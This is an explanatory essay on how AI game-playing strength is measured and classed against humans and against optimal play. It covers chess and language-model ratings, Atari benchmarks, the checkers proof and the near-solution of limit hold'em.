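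The number of rating points gained from extra search varies. Zhang and Sandholm measured this for Obscuro by playing copies with different thinking times against each other. Doubling the time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second gave a score of 56.4%, a gain of about 45 Elo points. Doubling it from eight to sixteen seconds gave 52.3%, a gain of about 16 points. Both results come from one program playing itself in one chess variant, so the gains against human opponents may differ.

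Stockfish also has a setting that is supposed to make it play at a chosen Elo rating, but the labels can be inaccurate. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which rated chess engines written by AI coding agents, found that the settings labeled 2400 and 2600 were only about 100 points apart in practice, and those labeled 1800 and 2200 about 300 apart. A faster computer also makes the same setting stronger. On a laptop, Stockfish's skill level 10 was rated about 2004, give or take 112, on a scale derived from games between engines.

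By contrast, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) assumed that Stockfish's level 7 was worth about 2500. On that basis, it rated its own chess-trained model at 2630 and called it stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. The two papers used different computers, time limits and reference ratings, so each rating of Stockfish may be right under its own conditions. But both cannot be right on a single human scale, because the lower level is rated 500 points above the higher one. The comparison with grandmasters is therefore doubtful, especially since the model never played one.

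### How well do language models play chess?

General-purpose language models have no chess rating, so in 2025 and 2026 researchers used engines to give them one. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) first tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Only models trained to reason at length scored above 50%. The others failed mostly because they did not follow instructions, for example by not producing a legal move in the allowed number of attempts, which counted as a loss. The scores therefore measure both how well a model plays and how well it follows instructions.

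The best models then played Dragon 1, a commercial engine with adjustable skill levels. Its developers estimated that the lowest level corresponds to a chess.com rating of about 250 and that each level above it adds 125. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, had a rating of about 758 on this scale. Kolasani and colleagues describe this as only slightly above average and far below master level.

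Newer models did much better in a different test, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The paper used networks of the Leela engine, whose strength on the Lichess rating scale was known, to rate eight engines between 1978 and 2865. Each language model then played 32 games, four against each engine, with both colors and from two openings.

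| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a small chess-trained language model | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

QUEEN is Bhaskar and colleagues' system, which joins a language model to a Leela network. The general-purpose models are well below the typical master, but much better than most people who know the rules. With only 32 games, luck could move the estimates for Gemini and Sol by up to about 175 points in either direction, so the 130-point gap between them is not reliable. The researchers wanted more games, but some cost over $15 each. The human ratings are for blitz, a fast form of chess, and come from Lichess rather than FIDE. A grandmaster needs a FIDE rating of 2500, well below the median Lichess rating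 for grandmasters.

Google's Game Arena produces chess ratings that look similar but have no human reference point. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle used it to compare 39 language models at ten games. They fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results, including 8,838 games of chess, and set the weakest model's rating in each game to zero. In chess the weakest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,648.

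Carbon's rating of 1648 means only that it is 1,648 points above Sonnet 4.5, the weakest model on the list, which is set at zero. On FIDE's list, 1648 would be the rating of an ordinary club player, but the two scales are not the same. If Sonnet 4.5 left the list, the next-weakest model would become zero and Carbon's rating would fall to about 1,597 without any new games. On the combined leaderboard for all ten games, which has a different zero, Carbon's rating is 424. The system is meant to compare models with each other, so this is not a fault, and it compares them efficiently by giving more games to pairs whose order is still uncertain.

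Three models appear in both studies, so in principle they could link the two scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 1,315 in Game Arena and 2201 on the Lichess scale, a difference of 886 points. The difference is 937 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,121 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the scales differed only by a constant, these differences would be equal apart from chance. Adding each of them to Carbon's 1,648 gives Lichess ratings of about 2530, 2580 and 2770, from just below the median international master to just above the median grandmaster.

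The same three differences would put o3 between 1820 and 2050 on Lichess, at least 1,000 points above the 758 that Kolasani and colleagues found on the chess.com scale. The two sites have separate rating pools, but much of the gap may come from the test conditions, because Kolasani and colleagues used o3 at low reasoning effort and gave it no record of the earlier moves. Having Gemini 4 Carbon play the eight engines that Bhaskar and colleagues used would give a more reliable estimate of its Lichess rating than adding up differences between leaderboards.

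## The outcome classes, and the question of which humans

A rating of 2200 means little to people who do not play chess, so accounts of AI milestones usually replace the number with a word such as "superhuman" or "human-level". An online encyclopedia's article on progress in AI defines five such classes. The table quotes the definitions and lists the games that the article's editors place in each class.

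| Class | Definition | Games, with the year the editors give |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | "it is not possible to perform better" | Tic-tac-toe; Connect Four (1988); checkers (2007); Rubik's Cube (mostly, 2010); two-player limit hold'em (2015) |
| Super-human | "performs better than all humans" | Backgammon (about 1995–2002); chess and Othello (about 1997); Scrabble (2006); *Jeopardy!* (2011); Arimaa (2015); shogi and Go (2017); no-limit hold'em with two players (2017) and six (2019); the racing game Gran Turismo Sport (2022) |
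| High-human | "performs better than most humans" | Bridge, card play only (2009); crosswords (about 2012); Freeciv (2016); Dota 2 (2018); StarCraft II and mahjong (2019); Stratego, Hanabi and Diplomacy without negotiation (2022) |
| Par-human | "performs similarly to most humans" | Many Atari 2600 games (2015) |
| Sub-human | "performs worse than most humans" | Angry Birds (as of 2020) |

The scheme is a convention of the encyclopedia's editors, and the article cites no source for the definitions. Taken literally, they leave almost no room between high-human and sub-human. A program that plays better than 51% of people is high-human because it plays better than most, while one that plays better than only 49% is sub-human because it plays worse than most. A program can perform "similarly to most" people only where many of them are about equally good.

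### Older and rival scales

Computer scientists were already sorting game programs into similar classes in 1990. In *Which games will survive?*, a paper for the 1990 Computer Olympiad, a London tournament for game-playing programs, Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991) predicted how strong programs would be by 2000. Hsu's lecture notes, *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024), list their five labels as solved, over champion, world champion, grand master and amateur. "Over champion" meant definitely better than the best human player, "world champion" meant equal to the best, and "grand master" meant better than most human players. They expected programs to have solved Connect Four and to be over champion at checkers, world champion at chess and amateur at Go on the full board.

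According to Hsu (2013), the 2002 survey *Games solved*, by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, used the same labels to predict the state of play in 2010. It correctly predicted that chess would move up to over champion and checkers to solved, while Go on the full board would stay at amateur. It also predicted that Othello would be solved by 2010, but that took until 2023, when Hiroki Takizawa showed that perfect play leads to a draw. Othello therefore now belongs in the encyclopedia's optimal class, although the editors list it as super-human.

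The encyclopedia's editors may have adapted these labels, but the only evidence is the resemblance. "Over champion" closely matches super-human, and Hsu's explanation of "grand master" is almost the definition of high-human. The older scale also has a class that the encyclopedia lacks, for programs about as good as the best player. Chinook's six draws with Tinsley fit that class well, as does Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov. On the encyclopedia's five-class scale, each program has to count as either better than everyone or only better than most.

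Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article on a website about AI safety and mathematics, has a finer scale. It reserves "superhuman" for a program that always wins and dates this to 2006 in chess, nine years after Deep Blue's match. The next level is "efficient", at which human advice no longer improves the program's play. A program far stronger than any person is still not efficient if it sometimes plays moves that a master can see are wrong. Arbital puts chess programs at about this level in 2016, when teams of a person and a computer were starting to lose to computers alone, but the article includes a request for a source.

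Arbital also points out that optimal play need not be super-human. The optimal class compares a program's play with the best possible play, whereas the other four compare it with people. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but only par-human.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by human percentiles. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of what people can, but the levels also apply to programs with a single skill. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, a system that outperforms 100% of humans. Level 4, called Virtuoso, requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Its examples are Deep Blue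 and AlphaGo, which the encyclopedia counts as super-human. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a list of human cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

The percentile makes the comparison more exact, but the result still depends on who counts as skilled. The 99th percentile is the 1,000th best player in a game with 100,000 skilled players, but the tenth best in a game with 1,000. In a game with few serious players, only a handful of people may separate level 4 from level 5.

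### Better than which humans?

The word "humans" in the five definitions could mean everyone, or only regular players, ranked players or professionals. Most people have never played Stratego, so almost any program that follows the rules plays it better than most humans. Being better than most regular players is harder, because they know the game. Ranked players are usually stronger still, since people who enter tournaments or compete on ladders tend to be keener. A program can be better than most ranked players and still lose nearly every game to a professional.

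In September 1983 Belle, a chess computer that Ken Thompson had designed at Bell Labs, reached a rating of 2203 and became the first program to rank as a US master. Creative Computing (1984), a computer magazine, wrote that a professional would consider Belle "a far cry from the likes of Bobby Fischer", but that an ordinary person would notice no difference between the two. Someone who loses every game to two opponents cannot tell from the results which is stronger.

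The Elo formula roughly estimates how Belle would have done against different people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, puts an average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200.

| Opponent | Rating | Belle's expected score | Belle's class, with such players as "humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 98% | High-human |
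| Player at the master threshold | 2200 | 50% | Par-human |
| Player at the grandmaster threshold | 2500 | 15% | Sub-human |
| Fischer at his peak | 2785 | 3% | Sub-human |

The scores are approximate because Belle's rating was American, while Fischer's rating and the grandmaster threshold are on FIDE's scale, and because the formula is less reliable for such large gaps. Even so, Belle belongs in three different classes depending on which humans it is compared with. The term "professional" is also imprecise. Plaat's textbook puts professional level at about 2400 instead of 2200, and a player at that level would score about three points out of four against Belle.

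Recent programs raise the same problem. QUEEN, the chess system that Bhaskar and colleagues built, had a Lichess rating just below the median grandmaster's. It is high-human among all Lichess users but about average among grandmasters. Calling it "human-level" would be misleading unless the comparison were with grandmasters.

The evidence for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego comes from matches against professionals or games on competitive ladders. Most humans would lose to any of these players, so a high-human result against them is much stronger than the definition requires. The class also covers both a program that beats nearly every professional and one that only beats most casual players.

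### Atari and the game tester

Atari games show how far a claim can change when researchers choose a different person for comparison. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets programs play more than 60 games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play many of these games from the screen image, with the same settings for every game. Most of the games have no opponent to beat, only a score. To compare games with very different scoring systems, the researchers converted each score into a percentage:

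normalized score = 100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a player gets by pressing buttons at random, and the human score came from a professional game tester. If random play scores 200 points and the tester scores 1,200, a program that scores 1,700 gets 150%. Researchers could average these percentages over dozens of games, and it became common to call anything over 100% "human-level" or "superhuman".

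Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that the tester was much weaker than the best human players. They found world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied and converted them to a scale on which the tester scores 100%. The median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, the leading general-purpose program at the time, had a median of about 200%.

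When Toromanoff and colleagues set 100% at the world record instead of the professional tester's score, Rainbow's published median fell to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in two games. In a game where the record is 4,400% on the old scale, the tester would score about 2.3% on the new one. Toromanoff and colleagues class anything below 10% as "poor", so a program can beat a professional tester and still count as poor.

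They also set uniform rules, because different papers had tested programs under different conditions. The games always respond to the same actions in the same way, so a program can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To prevent this, the game repeats the program's previous action 25% of the time. The program must choose from all 18 joystick actions, including ones that do nothing in a particular game. During training, an episode ends only when the game is over, whereas some earlier researchers had ended it after the loss of one life. Finally, the researchers report the average score over 100 consecutive games, not the score of the best version they found.

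Papers differed most in how long they let a game last. Many stopped it after 30 minutes, and some after five. A good program never dies in an easy game such as Atlantis, so its score depends mainly on the time allowed. People had set their records over several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore raised the limit to 100 hours and stopped a game earlier only if the program went five minutes without scoring. The table shows how the time limit affected Rainbow and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under otherwise identical rules.

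| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above the record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Even the better program was super-human in only four of the 58 games. Most of the fall came from changing the human used for comparison, which cut Rainbow's median from about 200% to 4.2% before any rules changed. Under the new rules, the median was 2.6% with a 30-minute limit and 2.8% with no limit. The drop from the new rules was still large in relative terms, about as big as Rainbow's whole improvement over DQN.

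Some of the low scores came from limiting every reward during training to between −1 and 1, which researchers had done to make games with different scoring systems easier to learn from. In Bowling, a strike then earned the program no more than knocking over one pin, so it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, the program found a bonus that kept coming back and collected it until time ran out.

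World records are a demanding and somewhat unfair standard, because a record is one person's best result after any number of attempts, whereas the program's score is an average over 100 games. Comparing averages would be fairer, but records do not include the record holder's average. A program that scores 3% of the record also does not necessarily have 3% of the record holder's skill, since in some games the score mostly measures how long the player survives. Records are suitable for testing whether a program beats all humans, but not whether it plays about as well as most of them. The encyclopedia's par-human label for "many Atari games" could therefore still be right. One tester's scores are weak evidence for or against it, because testers play games for a living.

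The results from 2019 also reflect a limited amount of practice. Toromanoff and colleagues trained their main programs on 200 million frames, or individual game images. When they used ten copies to gather about 1.2 billion frames of experience for one learner, its score rose from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix and from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also measured later programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero and Agent57, against the world records. It lists programs trained on 200 million frames separately from those trained on ten billion or more.

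### How long programs took to cross the human range

The high-human class runs from slightly above average to just below the champion, so a program can stay in it for a long time. In October 2020 AI Impacts published estimates of how long programs had taken to get from beginner level to the top of the human range.

| Task | Beginner level | End point | Years | Evidence for the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
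| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Chinook drew six games with Tinsley |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A program's rating passed Kasparov's |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional |

The end points are not equivalent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) labels the checkers end point "superhuman", but its text concludes only that Chinook was close to the best player's level. It also calls its data somewhat unreliable because the encyclopedia articles it used contradicted each other. The starting point could be as late as 1961, which would shorten the crossing to about 33 years.

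The StarCraft estimate has a similar problem. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, describes AlphaStar's level after its 5–0 win over the professional MaNa as "broadly high professional", but the accompanying table lists the end point as "superhuman". MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship series. The starting date of 1998 is also for the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a different game released 12 years later.

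The chess estimate depends on what counts as passing the best human. AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, ahead of Kasparov's 2851. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov, because winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. With the same starting point, using 1997 would shorten the time from beginner to best human from 49 years to 40. Neither date is exact, because the Swedish list and FIDE's list are separate rating pools. The starting point, a 1957 program rated about 800, is weaker still, because it comes from a graph with no source for that rating.

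*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on a later version of AlphaGo as well as the match against Ke Jie. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke Jie, which implies a lead of about 363 Elo points. With that lead, the new version would have been better than Ke Jie even if the older one could win only 12% of its games against him. The argument adds a rating gap between two programs to a gap between a program and a person, which is not always reliable. However, AlphaGo's 3–0 win makes it unlikely that the older version's chance of winning a game against Ke Jie was anywhere near as low as 12%.

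The chess dates give a rough width for the high-human class. Programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or about 43 a year. At that pace, going from an average player's 1500 to Kasparov's 2851 would take about 31 years. Belle allows a more direct check on the upper part of the range. It reached master level in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and 23 years before Rybka's rating passed his. A chess program called "high-human" could have been decades away from the world champion's level or nearly there.

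Chess programs' improvement did not slow after they passed the best human players. By July 2020 the strongest program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3558, a gain of 656 points in 14 years, or about 47 a year. Human ratings cover only part of the scale, and the top human rating can also change. AI Impacts suggests that Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 might have been lower if top players had not been able to learn from chess programs.

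The time programs take to cross the human range is not a reliable measure of its width, because progress also depends on methods. Go programs had passed beginners by 1987, but Hsu puts them at only 1 dan, a good amateur level, in 2010. In 2012 the program Zen beat a nine-dan professional, but only by starting with five extra stones in one game and four in another. Five years later, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player on equal terms. Go programs took more than 23 years to get from beginner to good amateur, and seven more to beat the top-ranked player.

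## Optimal play: checkers and limit hold'em

A program can beat every person alive and still make mistakes. To show that its play is optimal, meaning that no player could do better, researchers *solve* the game by working out the result when neither side makes a mistake. They have done this for checkers and, very nearly, for two-player limit hold'em poker.

### Degrees of solution

Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist, defined three degrees of solution in 1994. As Schaeffer and Lake (1996) explain in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, a game is *ultra-weakly solved* when someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is *weakly solved* when there is also a method for getting at least that result from the start, using a reasonable amount of computing. It is *strongly solved* when there is such a method for every position, including those that arise only after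 mistakes. Without the limit on computing, chess would already count as solved, because a program with unlimited time could try every sequence of moves.

A game with ten counters illustrates the difference. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave the opponent three. By the same reasoning, six and nine are losses, and seven, eight and ten are wins.

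| Degree | What it means for the ten-counter game | A real game solved to this degree |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The first player wins | Hex on large boards, where the first player wins but nobody knows how |
| Weak | The first player takes one counter, then always leaves six, three and finally none | Go-Moku, or five in a row |
| Strong | The result and the best move for every pile from one to ten | Tic-tac-toe; Awari, an African board game |

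A first player who follows the weak solution never has to move with nine, six or three counters, so the solution can leave those positions out. In a large game, a weak solution can leave out nearly all positions, which made a proof for checkers possible.

### Chinook against Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, led the Chinook project, which began in 1989 as an attempt to beat the best human checkers player. In 1990 the program came second to Marion Tinsley at the US Open without losing a game, drawing all four of its games with him. Second place made it the first program in any game to earn the right to challenge for a world title, which Tinsley held. The American and English checkers federations refused to allow the match. Tinsley, who was bored with human opponents because most played only for a draw, resigned his title and signed a contract to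 play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

Tinsley had shown his strength in a 1990 exhibition match against Chinook, winning one game and drawing thirteen. Schaeffer (1996) recalls in his obituary *Marion Tinsley* that when he played Chinook's tenth move in the game it lost, Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was looking twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better, but it would have had to look sixty moves ahead to find that the move lost.

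Tinsley and Chinook played for the title in London in August 1992. Schaeffer writes in *Man Versus Machine*, his account of the match, that he publicly predicted a 4–0 or 5–1 win for Tinsley and privately feared worse. Tinsley fell behind early but won four games to two, with 33 draws. Chinook's two wins were among Tinsley's seven career losses, and one of Tinsley's four wins was a forfeit in a position that should have been a draw.

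The result is weak evidence that Tinsley was the better player. If two equal players play six games without a draw, a given player wins at least four of them 34% of the time. Tinsley scored 20½ out of 39, which puts him about 18 points ahead by the Elo formula. He remained confident, telling Belsky (1992), in *A Checkered Career*, that he would be surprised if anybody could beat him.

For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Chinook had a faster computer and an opening library twelve times as large. The first six of a planned 20 games (Schaeffer, 2019) were draws, although Tinsley had to find the only saving move in the second. Just before the seventh, he said he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. The next day, August 18, he resigned the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995.

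Chinook became world man-machine champion without winning a game in the match. The six draws are very weak evidence of which player was stronger, because 85% of the games in the 1992 match were draws, and at that rate six in a row would happen about 37% of the time.

Checkers had a rating system comparable to that of chess, and a list from about the start of 1996 put Chinook first.

| Player | Rating |
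|---|---|
| Chinook | 2712 |
| Ron King | 2632 |
| Asa Long | 2631 |
| Don Lafferty | 2625 |

Tinsley had died, so the list could not show whether he or Chinook had been better. The ratings also predicted results between top players poorly. Chinook's 87-point lead over Lafferty implies an expected score of about 62%, but in three matches in 1994 and 1995 it won two games against him, lost one and drew 67, a score of just under 51%. Against King, who was rated almost the same as Lafferty, it had won seven games and drawn nine, a score of 72%. King took risks, which Lafferty rarely did. In checkers, a careful expert can draw nearly every game against a stronger opponent, so the size of a rating lead depends heavily on who the opponents are.

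Still, Chinook was almost certainly better than anyone then playing. Schaeffer and Lake report that it lost only one of 242 games against the strongest players. The University of Alberta's *Historical News* records that in November 1996 it won the US Open with 30 of 32 possible points, in what was probably its last tournament.

### How the checkers proof works

After Tinsley's death, the only higher standard left for measuring Chinook was perfect play. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so the game is now weakly solved. Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, far too many to store or examine, and the proof worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

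The researchers first worked backwards from the end, as in the ten-counter game. If only one piece is left on the board, its owner has won. The computer then worked out whether each position with two pieces was a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move, with perfect play by both sides. It went on to three pieces, then four, and by 2005 it had the result of every position with up to ten. The results, called *endgame tables*, cover 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The tables for eight pieces took seven years to calculate, from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, faster computers repeated the work in a month.

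The rest of the proof worked forwards from the opening. A program called the manager kept track of what had been proved and chose which positions to examine next. It sent them to about 50 computers, where Chinook searched each position for around 15 seconds. If this did not prove a result, a second program searched for another 100 seconds, following the line that seemed to need the least further work. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so pieces disappear quickly and the searches soon reached positions whose results were in the endgame tables.

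At first, the manager treated any position as a win if Chinook's score for it was high enough, which gave the researchers an outline of the proof based partly on estimates. They then raised the required score step by step, filling in the missing parts each time, until only proven wins counted.

To prove a draw, the team had to show that Black, who moves first, can avoid losing and that White can too. A player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good move at each turn, but must have an answer to everything the opponent might do. The first three moves of the proof show how much work this saves:

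- Black has seven possible opening moves. The researchers chose one, from square 9 to square 13, and showed that Black can get at least a draw after each of White's seven replies. This took seven lines.
- White's reply from 22 to 17 also guarantees White at least a draw, so this opening is exactly a draw.
- For each of Black's other six openings, they needed only one reply that saves White. In five cases the reply forces Black to capture, which leaves one line to check. In the sixth, Black has seven possible answers. This took another twelve lines.

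The team therefore had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. The same reduction applies at every later turn. In the best case, a proof requires examining only about the square root of the number of positions, which is about 20 billion in checkers. The actual search covered about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, because nobody knows in advance which move is the good one. Even with the endgame tables added, this is only about one in every four million positions.

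Calculations this long can contain errors. After the 1992 match, Chinook's developers found errors in its endgame tables, including one that had affected the first game against Tinsley. For the proof, Schaeffer and colleagues checked all their results for consistency, and other people independently verified important parts. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a single error deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the result for the starting position.

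The finding that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw surprised few experts, because most games between top players were already draws. In Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, called the method comparatively dumb. Deep Blue combined fast calculation with rules of thumb from human play, while the checkers proof relied on checking outcomes one by one.

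A program that uses the proof cannot lose from the standard starting position. In tournaments, however, organizers pick the first three moves at random from 144 openings, most of which the team did not have to solve. The proof also does not always show how to exploit an opponent's mistake, because proving a draw does not require it. Nor does it show how Chinook would have done against Tinsley in a long match, since a player who made almost no mistakes could have drawn almost every game against a perfect program.

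### Exploitability

Poker needs a different standard of perfection, because even a perfect player loses hands when the cards are bad. An optimal poker strategy does not lose *on average* against any opponent when the players take turns as dealer. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this, as its average loss per game, relative to perfect play, against an opponent who responds to it as well as possible. That opponent knows how often the strategy makes each move in each situation, but not which move it will make next.

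In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count +1 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this has three options:

- Always playing rock wins a quarter of the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.
- Always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25.
- Always playing scissors wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25.

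The best reply is paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25 per game. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply averages 0. This strategy is optimal, but on average it wins nothing from the player who favors rock.

| Strategy | Exploitability | Average result against the player who favors rock |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
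| Always paper | 1 | +0.25 |

Always playing paper makes money from the rock player's habit, but an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every game.

### Cepheus

In January 2015 a team at the University of Alberta and the Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin published a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. "Limit" means the rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch et al., 2015) describes how the program, Cepheus, came very close to optimal play.

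The game has about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible states, fewer than checkers, but it is harder to solve. The value of a poker move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, so the team could not store one value for each position and work backwards from the end.

The program played against itself and adjusted its strategy according to its *regret*, meaning how much better it would have done with a different move. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, scoring 1 point more, and scissors would have won, scoring 2 points more. In the next game, the program therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Over many games, the average of its strategies approaches the optimal one.

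Cepheus used a method called CFR+, which does this for every decision in the game. CFR+ also keeps a move's total regret from falling below zero, so a move that looked bad for a long time can return as soon as it proves useful. In practice the latest strategy was good enough that the team did not need the average. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers, or 900 years of work for a single processor core.

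The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 *mbb/hand*, or thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. At a table with a $10 big blind, the best possible opponent would win about one cent per hand from Cepheus on average. The strategy also confirmed players' long-held belief that the dealer has an advantage, which is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand.

An exploitability of 0.986 is not zero, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anyone could detect the difference by playing. They imagined an opponent who knows the best reply to Cepheus, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

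- This comes to 200 × 12 × 365 × 70, or about 61.3 million hands.
- The result of a single hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds. Averaged over 61.3 million hands, the uncertainty shrinks to 5 / √61,300,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 mbb/hand.
- Against a perfect strategy, luck alone would produce an average win of more than 1.64 times this amount, or 1.05 mbb/hand, only 5% of the time.

The expected win of 0.986 is just below 1.05, so Michael Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". Bowling said in the University of Alberta's *Poker-playing program knows when to fold 'em* (2015) that players who did all this "still cannot be certain they are actually winning".

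The claim that a lifetime of play could not show the difference needs qualifying. On the same assumptions, the perfect opponent would be ahead after about 94% of such lifetimes, and far enough ahead to pass the statistical test after about 46%. The standard is therefore a convention, and Cepheus only just meets it. It is still very strict, because no human could work out the best reply to Cepheus, let alone play it without error for 61 million hands.

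### Not losing and winning the most

An optimal strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average, but it may not win as much as possible from a weak player. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because a player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. In poker, mistakes such as folding good hands can lose money against an optimal strategy, so Cepheus profits from them without adapting to its opponent.

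The team measured how much people lose to Cepheus by letting them play it on a website. In an extended version of their paper with the same title, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report that visitors played about 3.6 million hands and lost 170 mbb/hand on average. Many left early, so the researchers looked only at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked the players by their results on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half, so that a lucky streak could not make a player look skilled. The top fifth lost 87 mbb/hand and the bottom fifth lost 225. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 mbb/hand from a weaker player. Because the website was free, even the best visitors may not have been experts or tried very hard.

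An opponent who adapts to a particular player could win far more than Cepheus. Polaris, an earlier Alberta program that narrowly beat professional players in 2008, lost about 22 mbb/hand to Cepheus but would have lost 235 to the best possible opponent. In The Dish's *A Computerized Card Shark* (2015), Neil Burch, a member of the Cepheus team, describes himself as very bad at poker and says that a professional might win more money from him than Cepheus would.

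When several checkers moves all keep the draw, Chinook picks the one that gives its opponent the most chances to go wrong. In April 1994 it played a test match against Derek Oldbury, who had become the official world champion after Tinsley's resignation, and won three games and drew nine. Chinook had already calculated a draw in all three games it won. Schaeffer and Lake suggest a fourth degree of solution, *ultra-strongly solved*, for a method that also improves the chances of beating opponents who make mistakes. In poker, aiming a strategy at one player's habits usually lets other opponents, or the same player later on, exploit it.

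Optimal play can also be assessed without human opponents. Bowling and colleagues calculated Cepheus's exploitability without playing it against people, and the checkers proof does not depend on Tinsley's games. But a game has to be small enough to analyze in this way. Chess has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and no-limit poker, in which players choose the size of their bets, is also far larger than the limit game. In both, researchers had to measure their programs against people.

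## Super-human play in chess and Go

Chess ratings gave researchers targets to aim for long before any program could challenge the world champion.

### The Fredkin prizes

In 1980 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up three prizes for computer chess at Carnegie Mellon University. Two were for reaching target ratings, and the largest was for beating the world champion.

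| Prize | Target | Winner | Year the winner met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | A US master's rating (2200) | Belle | 1983 |
| $10,000 | Performance above 2500 over 25 games in a row | Deep Thought | 1988 |
| $100,000 | Beating the world champion | Deep Blue | 1997 |

Sources give different years for when the chess machine Belle became a master. AAAI's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1997) gives 1981, which may be the year Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the machine. A Computer History Museum photograph caption, *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson* (1982), gives 1982. The Chessprogramming wiki gives 1983, the year Belle's rating reached 2203.

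Five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought. One of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, announced in AIList Digest (1988), an early email newsletter, that the computer had met the second target with a *performance rating* of about 2660. A performance rating is the rating that best fits a player's results in a particular set of games. The US federation still had to certify the results, which may be why some accounts date the award to 1989.

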